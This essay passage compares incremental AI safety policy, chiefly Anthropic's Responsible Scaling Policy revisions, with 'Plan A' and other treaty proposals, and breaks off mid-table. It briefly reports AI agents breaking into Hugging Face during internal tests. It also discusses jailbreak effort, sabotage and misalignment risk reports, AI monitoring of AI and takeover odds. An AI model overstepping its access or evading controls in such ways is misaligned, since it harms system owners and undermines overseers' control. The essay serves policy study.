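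Whether small steps are worth taking depends partly on how much the early ones reduce the risk. Suppose full safety requires ten equal steps. If each step removes a tenth of the danger, a developer that takes three does a lot of good. If the danger barely falls until the ninth step, the first three achieve almost nothing unless they make the later ones easier. Karnofsky thinks AI risk is closer to the first case. Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky about how hard alignment is has reason to think it is closer to the second.

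### How an if-then commitment works

An if-then commitment names a capability, a safeguard and a delay. The capability might be significantly helping someone with an undergraduate science degree to make and use a biological weapon. The safeguard would be filters that block such help and are hard to trick, and enough security to stop thieves from copying the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). If the developer finds the capability in tests before the safeguards are ready, it holds the model back, or stops training stronger ones, until they are.

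In practice, it is hard to tell whether the condition in an if-then commitment has been met. In May 2025, Anthropic could no longer make a good enough case that this risk was low, so it switched on stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). More than nine months later, and after a well-funded randomised trial, Karnofsky wrote that the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He calls the situation where a developer can't show that the risk is either low or high a "grey zone". He now thinks the designers of if-then commitments were mistaken to imagine a single line that a developer would cross early enough for serious danger to be prevented, but with clear enough evidence to persuade governments to act.

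A developer that stops while its rivals carry on may just fall behind, so METR suggested that companies include an escape clause. A developer could continue past its own limits if it believed that other companies' work was unacceptably dangerous and had tried everything else, including lobbying intensively for regulation. It would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was using the clause and that its own work was no longer safe.

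### The policy from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic was the first company to publish a policy of this kind. In the first version, it wrote that it would "commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's assessment for the research organisation GovAI, describes how the exception to this commitment changed. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version, in October 2024, it applied whenever a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic could then lower its own safeguards, but it would have to press the US government for regulation.

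The table lists the versions up to July 2026, mostly from the history of the policy that Anthropic (2026) keeps on its website.

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Defined AI Safety Levels and promised a pause if safeguards fell behind |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Separated capability thresholds from required safeguards, added a threshold for AI research and broadened the escape clause |
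| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Split the AI research threshold into two levels and added one for help to state weapons programmes |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Excluded attacks by sophisticated insiders from the ASL-3 security standard |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Dropped the general promise to pause and added a roadmap and risk reports |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clarified the AI research threshold and stated that Anthropic remains free to pause |
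| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Let the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Rewrote the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Kept the structure of version 3.0, with a more detailed test for automated AI research than 3.0 had |

Version 2.2 shows why people disagree about such revisions. Anthropic narrowed its security standard in the same month it began to apply it. A critic can say that the company weakened the standard just before having to meet it. But Karnofsky thinks that protecting the weights from skilled employees with authorised access was never realistic in the time available.

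The policy did change how the company acted. Protecting a model against jailbreaks, the tricks users try to get past its safeguards, requires work from many departments with other priorities. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have reached its present level of protection against people seeking chemical and biological weapons without something like the RSP. He is less sure that this was the best use of the effort.

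Readers of his post disputed how strong the protection is. Oliver Habryka of LessWrong estimated that anyone could get around it with about ten hours' work. He based this on a publicised jailbreak for a chemical weapon, which the protections did not cover at the time. One of the people behind that jailbreak replied that a later method, which did work for biology, took closer to 40 hours, and that Anthropic fixed the weakness after they reported it. Protection of this strength probably stops a casual amateur but not a patient, skilled group.

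The policy also spread. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that adopted similar frameworks, which they describe as a foundation for frontier AI rules in California, New York and the European Union. This is the best evidence for the incremental approach, because voluntary practice became law within about three years. But the part that became law was mostly the duty to have and publish a framework. Karnofsky admits that no government has come close to requiring specific ambitious safeguards, or a pause when a model reaches some level of ability.

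### What changed in version 3.0

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low. It explains that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The table paraphrases both lists.

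| If AI systems can ... | Anthropic alone will ... | Every developer should ... |
|---|---|---|
| help people with basic technical training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | make a strong argument that its models do not make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| help expert teams to make new weapons far deadlier than Covid-19 | extend those protections to more uses and advise policymakers on the threat | make the same argument for well-funded attackers, probably with security that can resist most states |
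| sabotage important work, such as the training of later AI systems | describe its models' abilities, its monitoring and the remaining risk | make a strong argument that its systems will not commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely |
| automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams | attempt ambitious security research, monitor all its critical development work and publish the findings | make a strong argument that no state, insider or AI system could use its models to cause a catastrophe |

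Under the old policy, the stricter demands in the last column were largely Anthropic's own promises. Williams and Freund describe the change as a new starting point. Anthropic used to begin with strong future safeguards that it could weaken if its rivals did not follow, but it now begins with weaker ones and will strengthen them if its rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic did not remove any protection already in place.

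In return, Anthropic promised more openness. It now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals, which it can change but will grade itself on. Every three to six months, it also publishes a Risk Report on how dangerous its models are and why it thinks the benefits justify the risk. These reports cover some models that it uses only internally, which matters because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during internal tests. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve any report in which Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by arguing that its rivals' models are dangerous anyway.

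An appendix describes what Anthropic will do in three situations involving competitors:

- If it has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that nobody else is close, it will delay development and release until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained. It may stop waiting if it loses its lead.
- If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will match their safety and delay if necessary.
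- If one competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a serious effort to do so but won't necessarily delay.

This list omits the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Neither promise of delay applies then. Karnofsky thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity, so the appendix is strictest in the circumstances he seems to find least likely.

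### How the new policy has worked

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a model passes the threshold for automated AI research if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The company also counts the threshold as passed if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible reason. Until February 2026, the policy also had a lower threshold, which a model passed if it could do the job of an entry-level remote researcher. Version 3.0 dropped that threshold, so a model now has to be far more capable before it crosses any threshold for AI research.

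Anthropic has met some of its roadmap goals. By April it had launched its ambitious security projects and finished an internal report on data retention, though neither shows that a model became safer. A third, harder goal was for its own method of finding jailbreaks to do at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme, who earn rewards for reporting them. Anthropic reports in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) that it reached this goal on 6 October, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run from April to September. Incrementalists hope for this kind of measurable progress, although Anthropic designed the test and judged the result itself.

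The risk reports let outsiders dispute particular claims, which was impossible when a company announced only that its model was safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August divides its case on misaligned models into eight claims, including that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It also lists ways the case could be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than the company believes.

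Williams and Freund still object that Anthropic is largely "grading its own homework". The policy requires a full outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out so much that readers cannot judge its conclusions. Karnofsky replies that few suitable reviewers exist and that an unfair one could do a lot of damage, since Anthropic could not respond publicly without revealing secrets. But Williams and Freund suggest promises that need no outside reviewer, such as minimum staffing for the roadmap's goals or board approval before releasing very capable models.

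### Why Karnofsky wanted the change

Karnofsky objects to the old policy mainly because it gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that its models were dangerous. If the company had declared that a model had crossed one of the highest thresholds, it would have had to slow down or stop, perhaps for years, while its rivals continued. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models fell short of the thresholds and that safeguards were on track. He does not think the company made any unreasonable decisions as a result.

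On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the change, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the first AI research threshold. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to publish a case explaining how it had dealt with the risks of misalignment. It voluntarily published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model instead, and then removed the threshold in version 3.0. This sequence supports Karnofsky's claim that the old thresholds distorted judgement. Instead of removing the threshold, Anthropic could have let someone with less at stake decide whether the model had crossed it.

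His second reason is that the company could not have met the old requirements in time. People understood the next safety level to require protecting the weights from state-backed hackers. Anthropic's leaders thought its models could well reach the relevant thresholds within two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to build such defences that quickly without halting most other work. Employees had worked hard towards ASL-3 because they could imagine succeeding, but the next level was so daunting that it led to either desperate gambles or ordinary small improvements. He compares this to a five-kilometre race, which he runs faster when he aims for a personal best than for a world record.

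The third reason is political. Anthropic wrote the first RSP in 2023, when strict regulation seemed most likely, and Karnofsky hoped that policies like it would help build a consensus for such rules. By 2026 he saw little interest in them among policymakers, who cared a great deal about whether a safety practice would slow the industry down. He thinks a company that paused alone in that climate would look "deluded and over-alarmist", and its rivals would find it easier to raise money and hire. He also doubts that using the escape clause would have alarmed anyone. He accepts that a pause by one company could be right in future, but he does not trust anyone to write down the conditions in advance.

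Karnofsky works for Anthropic, so he has a stake in the answer. But Williams and Freund also came to see the new policy more favourably than they first did. They think it is better for a company to be honest about what it will do than to maintain a promise it would not honour, and they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. They still think dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will weaken their own promises without adding the new reports.

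### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Critics reply that a promise its maker can revise at will was never a commitment. Habryka compares the RSP to a website that promises never to share its users' private messages, then changes its privacy policy a week later and shares them. Users would be right to feel deceived even though the site had followed its own rules.

How far the comparison holds depends on what Anthropic led people to expect. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected much of the evidence in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He quotes an earlier exchange in which someone complained that the RSP did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic had evidently not read it. Habryka adds that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the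 company even if it later wanted to back out. Hubinger now says he was explaining where the limits were and did not mean that they would never change.

Karnofsky points out that Anthropic always reserved the right to revise the policy. He also argues that revising it was not easy, since he began pushing for the new version in February 2025 and needed a year. But he accepts that the company is responsible for giving the impression that it had bound itself. Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, writes that the first version and many employees' statements about it made the promises sound much firmer than they were, and that this showed poor judgement and deserves criticism.

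The critics seem right about the impression the policy gave, and Anthropic seems right about what the text said. This matters because nobody could sue the company for breaking its policy, so public anger was the main way to enforce it. Mowshowitz notes that Karnofsky treats that anger as a sign that people misunderstood RSPs, when it was the only thing that gave them force. Anthropic went ahead despite the damage to its reputation, which suggests that the damage was too small to hold a company to an expensive promise.

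Even so, few of the critics wanted Anthropic to stop building more powerful models simply because it had once said it would. Habryka calls the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thinks the company was right to abandon it, though he would like it to stop for other reasons. He objects that Anthropic should never have made the promise, and he thinks people should trust its next one less.

### What people did because they believed it

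Broken promises do more harm when people have acted on them. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, argues that Anthropic used the RSP to dismiss critics and to recruit people who cared about safety. He also thinks the company used it to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more open to strict rules. Thomas agrees that the RSP played some part in recruitment but disputes the point about regulation, because he thinks the aim was to get if-then rules into law by showing that they worked. Karnofsky has seen few specific accounts of who promised what to whom, and who changed their plans as a result.

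Habryka gives an example of a belief that affected people's plans. Some people told him that the United States had to build powerful AI before China did. When he replied that China would steal the weights, they answered that Anthropic had committed to preventing this. They were relying on security that, according to Karnofsky, the company had no plausible way to build in time.

Habryka estimates that about 60% of AI safety's talent and money went into plans built on if-then commitments. Under these plans, evaluation groups such as METR and Apollo Research would identify when a model had become dangerous, and companies or governments would then act. He thinks campaigners should instead have asked for measures that slow AI development directly, such as legal liability for harm or limits on new data centres.

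Habryka's estimate is probably too high, though nobody has counted the people involved. Karnofsky replies that work on evaluations began before if-then commitments and has other uses, and that most people in AI safety work on neither. Beth Barnes, who leads METR, said that only about two or three of its staff had been working full-time on technical AI safety before they joined. Another commenter listed 14 who had a background in AI safety. Barnes admitted that she had at first overstated her claim, but stood by her figure for full-time technical work and argued that many people on the list had not been doing such work. Even if METR had hired all 14 from other safety jobs, they would be a small part of a field of about 1,100. Habryka's percentage depends much more on safety teams inside companies, where the RSP set priorities for work that might have gone on without it.

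The work on evaluations remained useful after the promise to pause disappeared. When OpenAI needed outsiders to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, METR had people who knew how to study the behaviour of AI agents. The incremental approach produced measurement tools, as its supporters had hoped, but it did not create a reliable duty to act on the results.

### Who creates political will

Karnofsky treats weak political will as a fact that companies have to plan around. One of his readers, I.M.J. McInnis, objects that leading developers help to create it. McInnis argues that politicians would take a pause more seriously if Amodei told the public it was possible and desirable, but that Amodei had instead used several essays to dismiss the idea. Williams and Freund make the milder argument that if Anthropic believes only regulation can stop a race between companies, it should campaign for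 regulation harder than it has.

A defender of Anthropic answered that the new RSP is itself a form of campaigning, because the company publishes its risks and states what the whole industry would need to do. That is true, but few voters or legislators will read the policy. Karnofsky's statement that "we can't leave this up to the companies" appears deep in a very long post for specialists.

Karnofsky argues that governments can most easily require what companies already do. Mowshowitz sees another tension here, because a company that drops a promise would then make it harder to turn that promise into law. Karnofsky answers that pausing was something companies promised but never practiced, and that safeguards they have actually adopted will persuade legislators better. He seems right about the past, since three years of promises to pause produced no law requiring it.

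Amodei's position changed during 2026. In September he called for a slower pace, close to what McInnis had asked for in the spring. On 19 November the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had activated part of its RSP as it prepared to sell shares to the public, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

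This is awkward for the most cynical critics. Yudkowsky had written that, as far as he could recall, AI companies always abandon expensive safety promises when the time comes to keep them. Mowshowitz had promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for a long time at real cost. In December it was too early to say whether this pause would qualify, and halting general release does not stop a company from training stronger models or using them itself. But Mowshowitz had also written that he had more hope of a company taking a stand now than keeping a promise to take one later, and the pause fits that view well.

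It also gives Karnofsky some support, because Anthropic stopped releasing models nine months after dropping its general promise to do so. Still, others can plan around a firm commitment. If Anthropic had published the conditions for this pause a year earlier, and people had believed them, rivals could have offered to match the pause and regulators could have checked when it was safe to end.

### Growing used to the risk

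People who work within current norms may also stop noticing how bad those norms are. In 2023 Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research gave a talk about how a developer might align very powerful AI if it had to do so soon. He imagined a company that feared that if it held back its own AI, somebody else's would cause a catastrophe. The company would use AI systems to help check other systems' answers, and would test its models in staged situations where they seemed to have a chance to seize power.

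When he published the talk, he added that he now thought his attitude in it was far too relaxed. He thought there was a 10–20% chance that AI would take over if companies followed this sort of plan and deployed such AI within ten years. He called this risk "totally unacceptable" for companies to impose on the world, and said he had lost sight of how terrible it was.

He gave several reasons for the lapse. His own estimate had once been much higher, so 10–20% felt low. He spent a lot of time arguing with people who were more pessimistic, so he was usually defending a plan's chances. He also saw his job as making the best of whatever situation developers ended up in, and left preventing it to others. Each of these is reasonable for someone who wants to improve matters step by step, but together they led him to compare the plan with worse plans and forget to compare it with an acceptable level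 of risk.

He did not give up on incremental work, because he expected companies to do something even riskier if nobody improved their plans. But he began to think that people should aim for a risk of about 1%, for example by spreading the automation of research over a decade instead of a year. He realised his mistake mainly by talking to Barnes and to his colleague Ryan Greenblatt. Barnes was working on safety standards for developers, and he thought his own plan would probably fail them. This incremental project helped to correct him because its standards described what would be safe, not just what would be better than usual.

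Anthropic's list of recommendations for the whole industry could have the same effect on its own staff, if they keep comparing it with what the company does. The company has also promised to state in its Risk Reports when a model poses a significant risk, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous. But Chris Painter of METR worries that without fixed thresholds the danger could rise slowly and never set off an alarm. Employees who read every few months that the risk is somewhat higher, and that the benefits still justify it, could get used to the risk as Shlegeris did.

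## Planning from the norms society ought to have

The better-norms approach starts with the norms of a society that took AI risk seriously. Its supporters describe these norms in enough detail for others to find mistakes in them, and judge present conduct against them. They need not expect anyone to adopt the whole plan. "We think it's still good to recommend what would actually be good," Daniel Kokotajlo says in Axios' *First look* (2026), even if the audience will probably not listen.

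In 2025, former OpenAI researcher Kokotajlo and his team at the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a forecast that ended in either human extinction or permanent rule by a few people. Critics complained that it offered no practical way out. The team responded in July 2026 with AI 2040: Plan A, a year-by-year story in which governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The announcement, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction".

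The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote small parts of the scenario, argues for this approach in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). He says that most proposals amount to regulating a little more or a little less, and that nobody can choose between them without knowing where they are supposed to lead. He treats Plan A as a minimum standard, so a politician who wants to ban data centres or scrap safety rules should be able to describe a future at least as good. Alexander also cites the economist Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens in a crisis, when whoever has a plausible plan ready shapes what comes next.

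Kokotajlo expects even a successful response to be messy. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview from late July 2026, he compares it to a war, which nobody wins without planning even though it never goes according to plan.

### How Plan A would work

In the scenario, AI dominates the 2028 presidential election, and in 2029 the new president proposes a deal to China. By then companies are close to an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems take over the research that improves AI and progress speeds up sharply. The authors assume that American leaders choose wisely from this point on, but they try to show every other country acting in its own interest, including by cheating. They think China would accept the deal because it also fears losing control, and because it is behind and would gain from an enforced tie.

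Neither government has to trust the other. Only a few companies design AI chips and a few factories make them, so the two governments could jointly control the supply. They would find existing chips through sales records and by looking for data centres, which are hard to hide because the largest use as much electricity as a power plant produces. This would locate an estimated 98.5% of all chips. Both countries would then move their chips to licensed data centres, where each side's inspectors could check what the other was doing.

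Alexander thinks the monitoring equipment would take one or two years to get ready. 80,000 Hours puts its initial cost in the single-digit billions of dollars and says it would make each new data centre perhaps 0.1% to 1% more expensive. Each country would regulate its own companies while the others checked, so there would be no world regulator.

Developers would also have to publish how they train their most advanced models, which Kokotajlo described to Axios as "everything but the model weights". Customers' conversations would stay private. With this information, outside researchers could spot dangerous practices, and the public could learn what values a company was building into its systems. Openness would also help other companies catch up, which the authors want because they rank concentrated power just below loss of control among the dangers of superintelligence.

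From the early 2030s, both governments would raise a shared ceiling on AI abilities at the same rate, stopping in the mid-2030s at systems about as capable as the best human experts. Companies would keep these systems in guarded data centres, watched by AI systems from other companies and countries, with network connections so slow that copying a model's weights out would take decades. Billions of copies of the systems would then work on alignment. Around 2040, if people were very confident that the work had succeeded, they would give AI systems the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons, and superintelligence would follow. If the work had not succeeded, the pause could continue indefinitely.

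The authors do not recommend going much slower, because they expect the deal to collapse eventually. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years by Alexander's count, and the last treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear weapons expired in 2026. A government could also secretly build a dangerous system with the missing 1.5% of chips, which the authors calculate would take more than a decade. As chips and training methods improve, small groups will eventually be able to train dangerous systems on equipment that nobody can track.

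If the deal collapsed, the results would be worse the later it happened, because computing power keeps growing during the slowdown and a renewed race would start with much more of it. The authors propose letting each side destroy whatever the other has built since the deal. The United States would put its new data centres in a country such as Mongolia, and China would put its own in one such as Canada, so that the other side could destroy them without killing anyone or starting a world war. They call this "mutually assured compute destruction", after nuclear deterrence.

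Even so, few people would find the decade slow. At its fastest, the economy in the scenario doubles every year. By 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have paid work, and everyone else lives well on a public dividend that began at $25,000 a year in 2033.

### Judging 2026 by Plan A

The plan rests on four principles, which the table compares with conduct in late 2026.

| Principle | Under Plan A | In late 2026 |
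|---|---|---|
| Buy time | Governments forbid a rapid intelligence explosion | Companies pause when they choose, and no US federal law limits the pace |
| Open up research | Developers publish their training methods and safety techniques | Developers mostly decide what to publish |
| Spread AI widely | Companies in several countries reach similar abilities | Anthropic has halted the general release of new advanced models |
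| Keep progress reversible | Each side can destroy the other's new data centres | The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI incidents |

An incrementalist would count Anthropic's halt as progress, because the company slowed down at its own expense. By Plan A's standard, the halt could make matters worse. Plan A aims to close the gap between what the company has and what the public understands, and that gap will widen if Anthropic keeps training stronger models and using them for its own research.

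Even Plan A fails a stricter test. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if governments adopt the plan, and compares this to playing Russian roulette with everyone. If catastrophe means that everyone dies, a 15% risk over the 14 years to 2040 is about 1% a year, which is 100 times the limit that British regulators set for the public's risk from a nuclear plant. He recommends the plan only because he thinks the alternatives are worse. The plan describes what a careful society would do if it started late, among rivals it could not trust. People who plan from better norms therefore still have to guess what is feasible, and different guesses will lead to different ideals.

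### Stricter plans

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, would not approach superintelligence until alignment is solved, even if that takes decades. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, presents a draft treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. People could still use existing AI systems.

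The ban would start at training runs one hundredth the size that would trigger duties for American developers under the FRONTIER Act. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about four times the permitted computation. The coalition would also forbid some research, because better methods could make a small training run dangerous.

Scher and colleagues insist on worldwide enforcement. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a US–China deal that other countries ignored might gain a couple of years. They admit that their treaty would give up useful technology and the American lead, risk leaking secrets to inspectors and create some openings for authoritarian rule. They also write that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

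"A Narrow Path", a 2024 plan from the campaign group ControlAI, would forbid superintelligence for 20 years. Governments would use the time to build international institutions that could prevent conflict over AI, and researchers would learn to build powerful systems that people can understand and control. The plan assumes that countries can keep to an agreement for two decades, which Plan A doubts. MIRI's treaty assumes that alignment is too hard for a gradual approach. If alignment is only fairly hard, the treaty would postpone new medicines and many other benefits, even though a shorter delay might have been as safe.

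MIRI and the AI Futures Project disagree most sharply about openness. In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader argued that researchers who can publish freely will eventually find a method efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware, making limits on data centres useless. He wanted criminal penalties for spreading such discoveries. Another reader pointed out that the American and Chinese governments would then share a dangerous secret, and each could use it without the other's knowledge. One of the scenario's authors was open to tighter restrictions but worried that they would make it harder for the public to judge the risk. Openness does little harm and makes cheating easier to detect if most progress depends on large amounts of computing power, but it could be fatal if a small team can make the decisive discovery.

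### Principles for people inside the race

Better norms can also apply to one person's decisions. In 2024, William Saunders, who had worked on alignment at OpenAI for three years, wrote down his principles for people in a race to build AGI. He wanted rules that would limit the damage if the person following them was biased, misinformed or under pressure from colleagues. He thought anyone making a risky decision should seek the broadest legitimate authority for it. He also thought anyone who joins a race should have a way out, find out whether the rival is really racing, and seriously try the alternatives, and that nobody should give power to people or organisations that others cannot hold to account.

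Saunders began thinking about such rules when OpenAI was drafting its own framework for dangerous models. The first draft did not say whether the company would release a model it had placed in the highest risk category, and a senior executive asked whether staff might sometimes want to. Saunders and several others objected, and OpenAI added a commitment not to release such models unless it could first reduce the risk. He still disliked that the chief executive had the final decision, and he later resigned because he had lost trust in the company's leaders.

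Saunders's most demanding principle forbids imposing significant risks on other people without overwhelming evidence of a net benefit. He suggested that the benefits might have to be ten times the harms. A reader objected that this would stop an honest developer from doing almost anything risky, though he conceded that this might be the right result. Saunders then replaced the ratio with something closer to 95% confidence that an action does more good than harm, after allowing for one's own bias. His principles don't require a treaty, but they depend on employees who will speak up even when it hurts them and managers who will sometimes listen.

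### Hopes mixed with forecasts

Supporters and critics both call Plan A a wish list. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher whom the AI Futures Project paid to criticise drafts, objects that it mixes what its authors want with what they think is likely. In Plan A, people hand power to AI in 2040, but a reader can't tell whether the authors consider that the best date or the latest one that politics would allow. Ngo would prefer a much slower handover that ordinary citizens could understand and consent to, and he advised removing every date after the deal.

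Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* reports that the authors would also like a slower handover, and this preference rather supports Ngo's complaint. Thomas Larsen, one of the authors, answers that a supplement separates the hopes from the forecasts. But far more people will remember the date in the title than will read a supplement. A plan meant to serve as a standard should make it easy to see which parts are the standard and which are forecasts.

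Marius Hobbhahn, the researcher whose virus scenario Barnett criticised, first thought the plan needed too many unlikely things to go right. He then decided that the problem was simply hard and that this was the best plan available. Both reactions can be correct. A plan with poor odds is worth having if the alternatives have worse odds, but not if it takes people and money from something more likely to work.

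### Whether any government would do it

The authors put the chance that governments adopt Plan A, or something like it, at 5–20%. Kokotajlo gives the plan a 15% chance of failing after adoption, which implies a 4–17% chance that it is adopted and succeeds. These are rough guesses, and Lawfare notes that Kokotajlo soon changed his estimate of how likely adoption is.

Several critics Mowshowitz quotes think the two governments could not agree on terms, because the United States would insist on staying ahead and China would refuse to sign anything that kept it behind. Another critic could not imagine Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centres in their country, especially once they heard that the site was an easy target for an American attack.

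Mowshowitz accepts that a deal would be hard to find, but he notes that in January 2020 hardly anyone would have predicted lockdowns and trillions of dollars in cash payments. Kokotajlo's example is the Second World War, when the United States and the Soviet Union planned campaigns together while Soviet agents spied on the American atomic bomb project. Both examples show that governments can do extraordinary things once people are dying and everyone can see the emergency, but Plan A requires them to act before then.

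A government that did become alarmed about AI might choose a simpler response. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement wondered why no president in the scenario just takes over the AI companies. Candidates competing to be toughest on AI could find seizure easier to explain than a treaty, and the United States once banned alcohol outright. The reader also doubted that politicians would connect AI with China unless they had already accepted the AI safety community's view that the United States and China are racing to superintelligence.

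Ngo expects AI to disrupt American and Chinese politics so badly that leaders in both countries will become cautious for domestic reasons, and he fears that plans that assume a race help to start one. Kokotajlo has moved some way towards Ngo's view. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, partly because Chinese developers build largely on American progress. This plan would need China's consent only at the second stage, and the first stage looks much like ordinary legislation.

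### Who would hold the power

The technology writer Ramez Naam, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, grants that the authors want to prevent authoritarian rule but calls their proposals "profoundly authoritarian". He thinks controls on chips and research violate at least the spirit of the US constitution's protections for free speech and against unreasonable searches. Mowshowitz answers that free countries already accept income tax reporting, drug laws and wartime restrictions, and that without a plan, control would pass to a few companies or to AI systems.

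Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, is more sympathetic than most people who fear central control. He notes that some ways of stopping AI concentrate power much more than others. If any of several countries can trigger a halt for everyone, none of them can use the halt to disarm its opponents while exempting itself. Plan A is fairly close to this arrangement, and its requirement for open research also weakens the largest companies.

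That protection depends on each country destroying the other's data centres when it catches the other cheating. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, doubts that they would. Plan A slows progress in software while computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The paper estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster, so a hundredfold increase would make it about 25 times faster. If the deal broke down in 2033, an explosion that would once have taken a year would take about two weeks. In 2040 it would take less than a day. Davidson compares the extra computing power to dry tinder piled up in a city that is trying to keep out a fire.

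Nuclear deterrence works because each side holds back from attacking for fear of retaliation. Under Plan A, Davidson points out, the same fear would protect a country that cheated, because a rival that destroyed its data centres would expect to lose its own. The rival would also have to destroy the chip factories and robots that could replace those data centres, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. A president who hesitated for a few days might be too late. Davidson also fears that China, having caught up under the deal, would be far better placed than today to win the race that followed.

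How much this matters depends on how dangerous the world would have been without a deal. If an intelligence explosion were 99% likely to kill everyone anyway, speeding it up could hardly make things worse. If the risk were 10% and progress would otherwise have been gradual, the stored computing power could turn a moderate danger into an extreme one. Davidson agrees with the basic logic of slowing down, but he would start by freezing the number of chips and letting software improve slowly, because governments could add chips later but would struggle to give up ones they already had. However, the software advances his plan relies on may produce systems whose reasoning people cannot read.

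### If superintelligence is not close

Plan A would be a serious mistake if AI progressed slowly. Mowshowitz, who thinks superintelligence is probably near, agrees that nobody should adopt anything so disruptive if superintelligence will not arrive before 2050. The journalist Timothy B. Lee told readers he hardly knew where to begin with the scenario, because of an "epistemic chasm" between people who think superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful and people like him who do not.

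Pethokoukis (2026), in *Superintelligence soon*, finds the economic argument weak even for a reader who accepts the technical one, and he wonders how far this undermines the policy advice. The weakness undermines it only partly. If companies took much longer to put AI to use, the scenario would no longer include the dividends or the annual doubling of the economy, but an AI system that could escape its developer's control would be just as dangerous. Public support for the plan would be harder to win, though, because its authors promise the public great wealth during the wait.

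Buterin does not know which of the two worlds he lives in, and he proposes that the two sides agree on triggers in advance. If unemployment passed 25%, say, or somebody caused an exceptionally bad pandemic, the sceptics would become more open to a pause. Each side could agree to this while expecting events to prove it right. One sceptic has made a similar offer to support international limits if AI pushed annual economic growth above 10% or put more than 20% of workers out of a job.

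Mowshowitz likes the idea but asks who would make such an agreement and who would honour it, since people have repeatedly ignored what they once called red lines. The proposed triggers could also come after the intelligence explosion they are meant to warn of. Kokotajlo complains that AI companies are automating their own research before other people's work. If they succeed, the explosion could begin while unemployment is still low. A trigger based on how much AI research a company's own systems do would come earlier, though outsiders would need access to the company to check it.

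Nate Soares of MIRI criticizes Plan A from the other side. He thinks that people who use AI systems to help with alignment will probably settle on wrong answers. He would rather shut down AI development, but he does not consider an attempt at Plan A hopeless, because it might produce evidence that persuades leaders to stop.

### Plans for several levels of political will

Some researchers prepare different plans for different levels of public and political support, so that people have something useful to do whatever the level turns out to be. AI 2040 sketches four alternatives to its main plan, and 80,000 Hours goes through them with Kokotajlo.

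| Plan | What the US government does | Delay gained |
|---|---|---|
| D, the default | Helps its companies race ahead | None |
| C, "burn the lead" | Adds rules mild enough to stay ahead of China | A few months at most |
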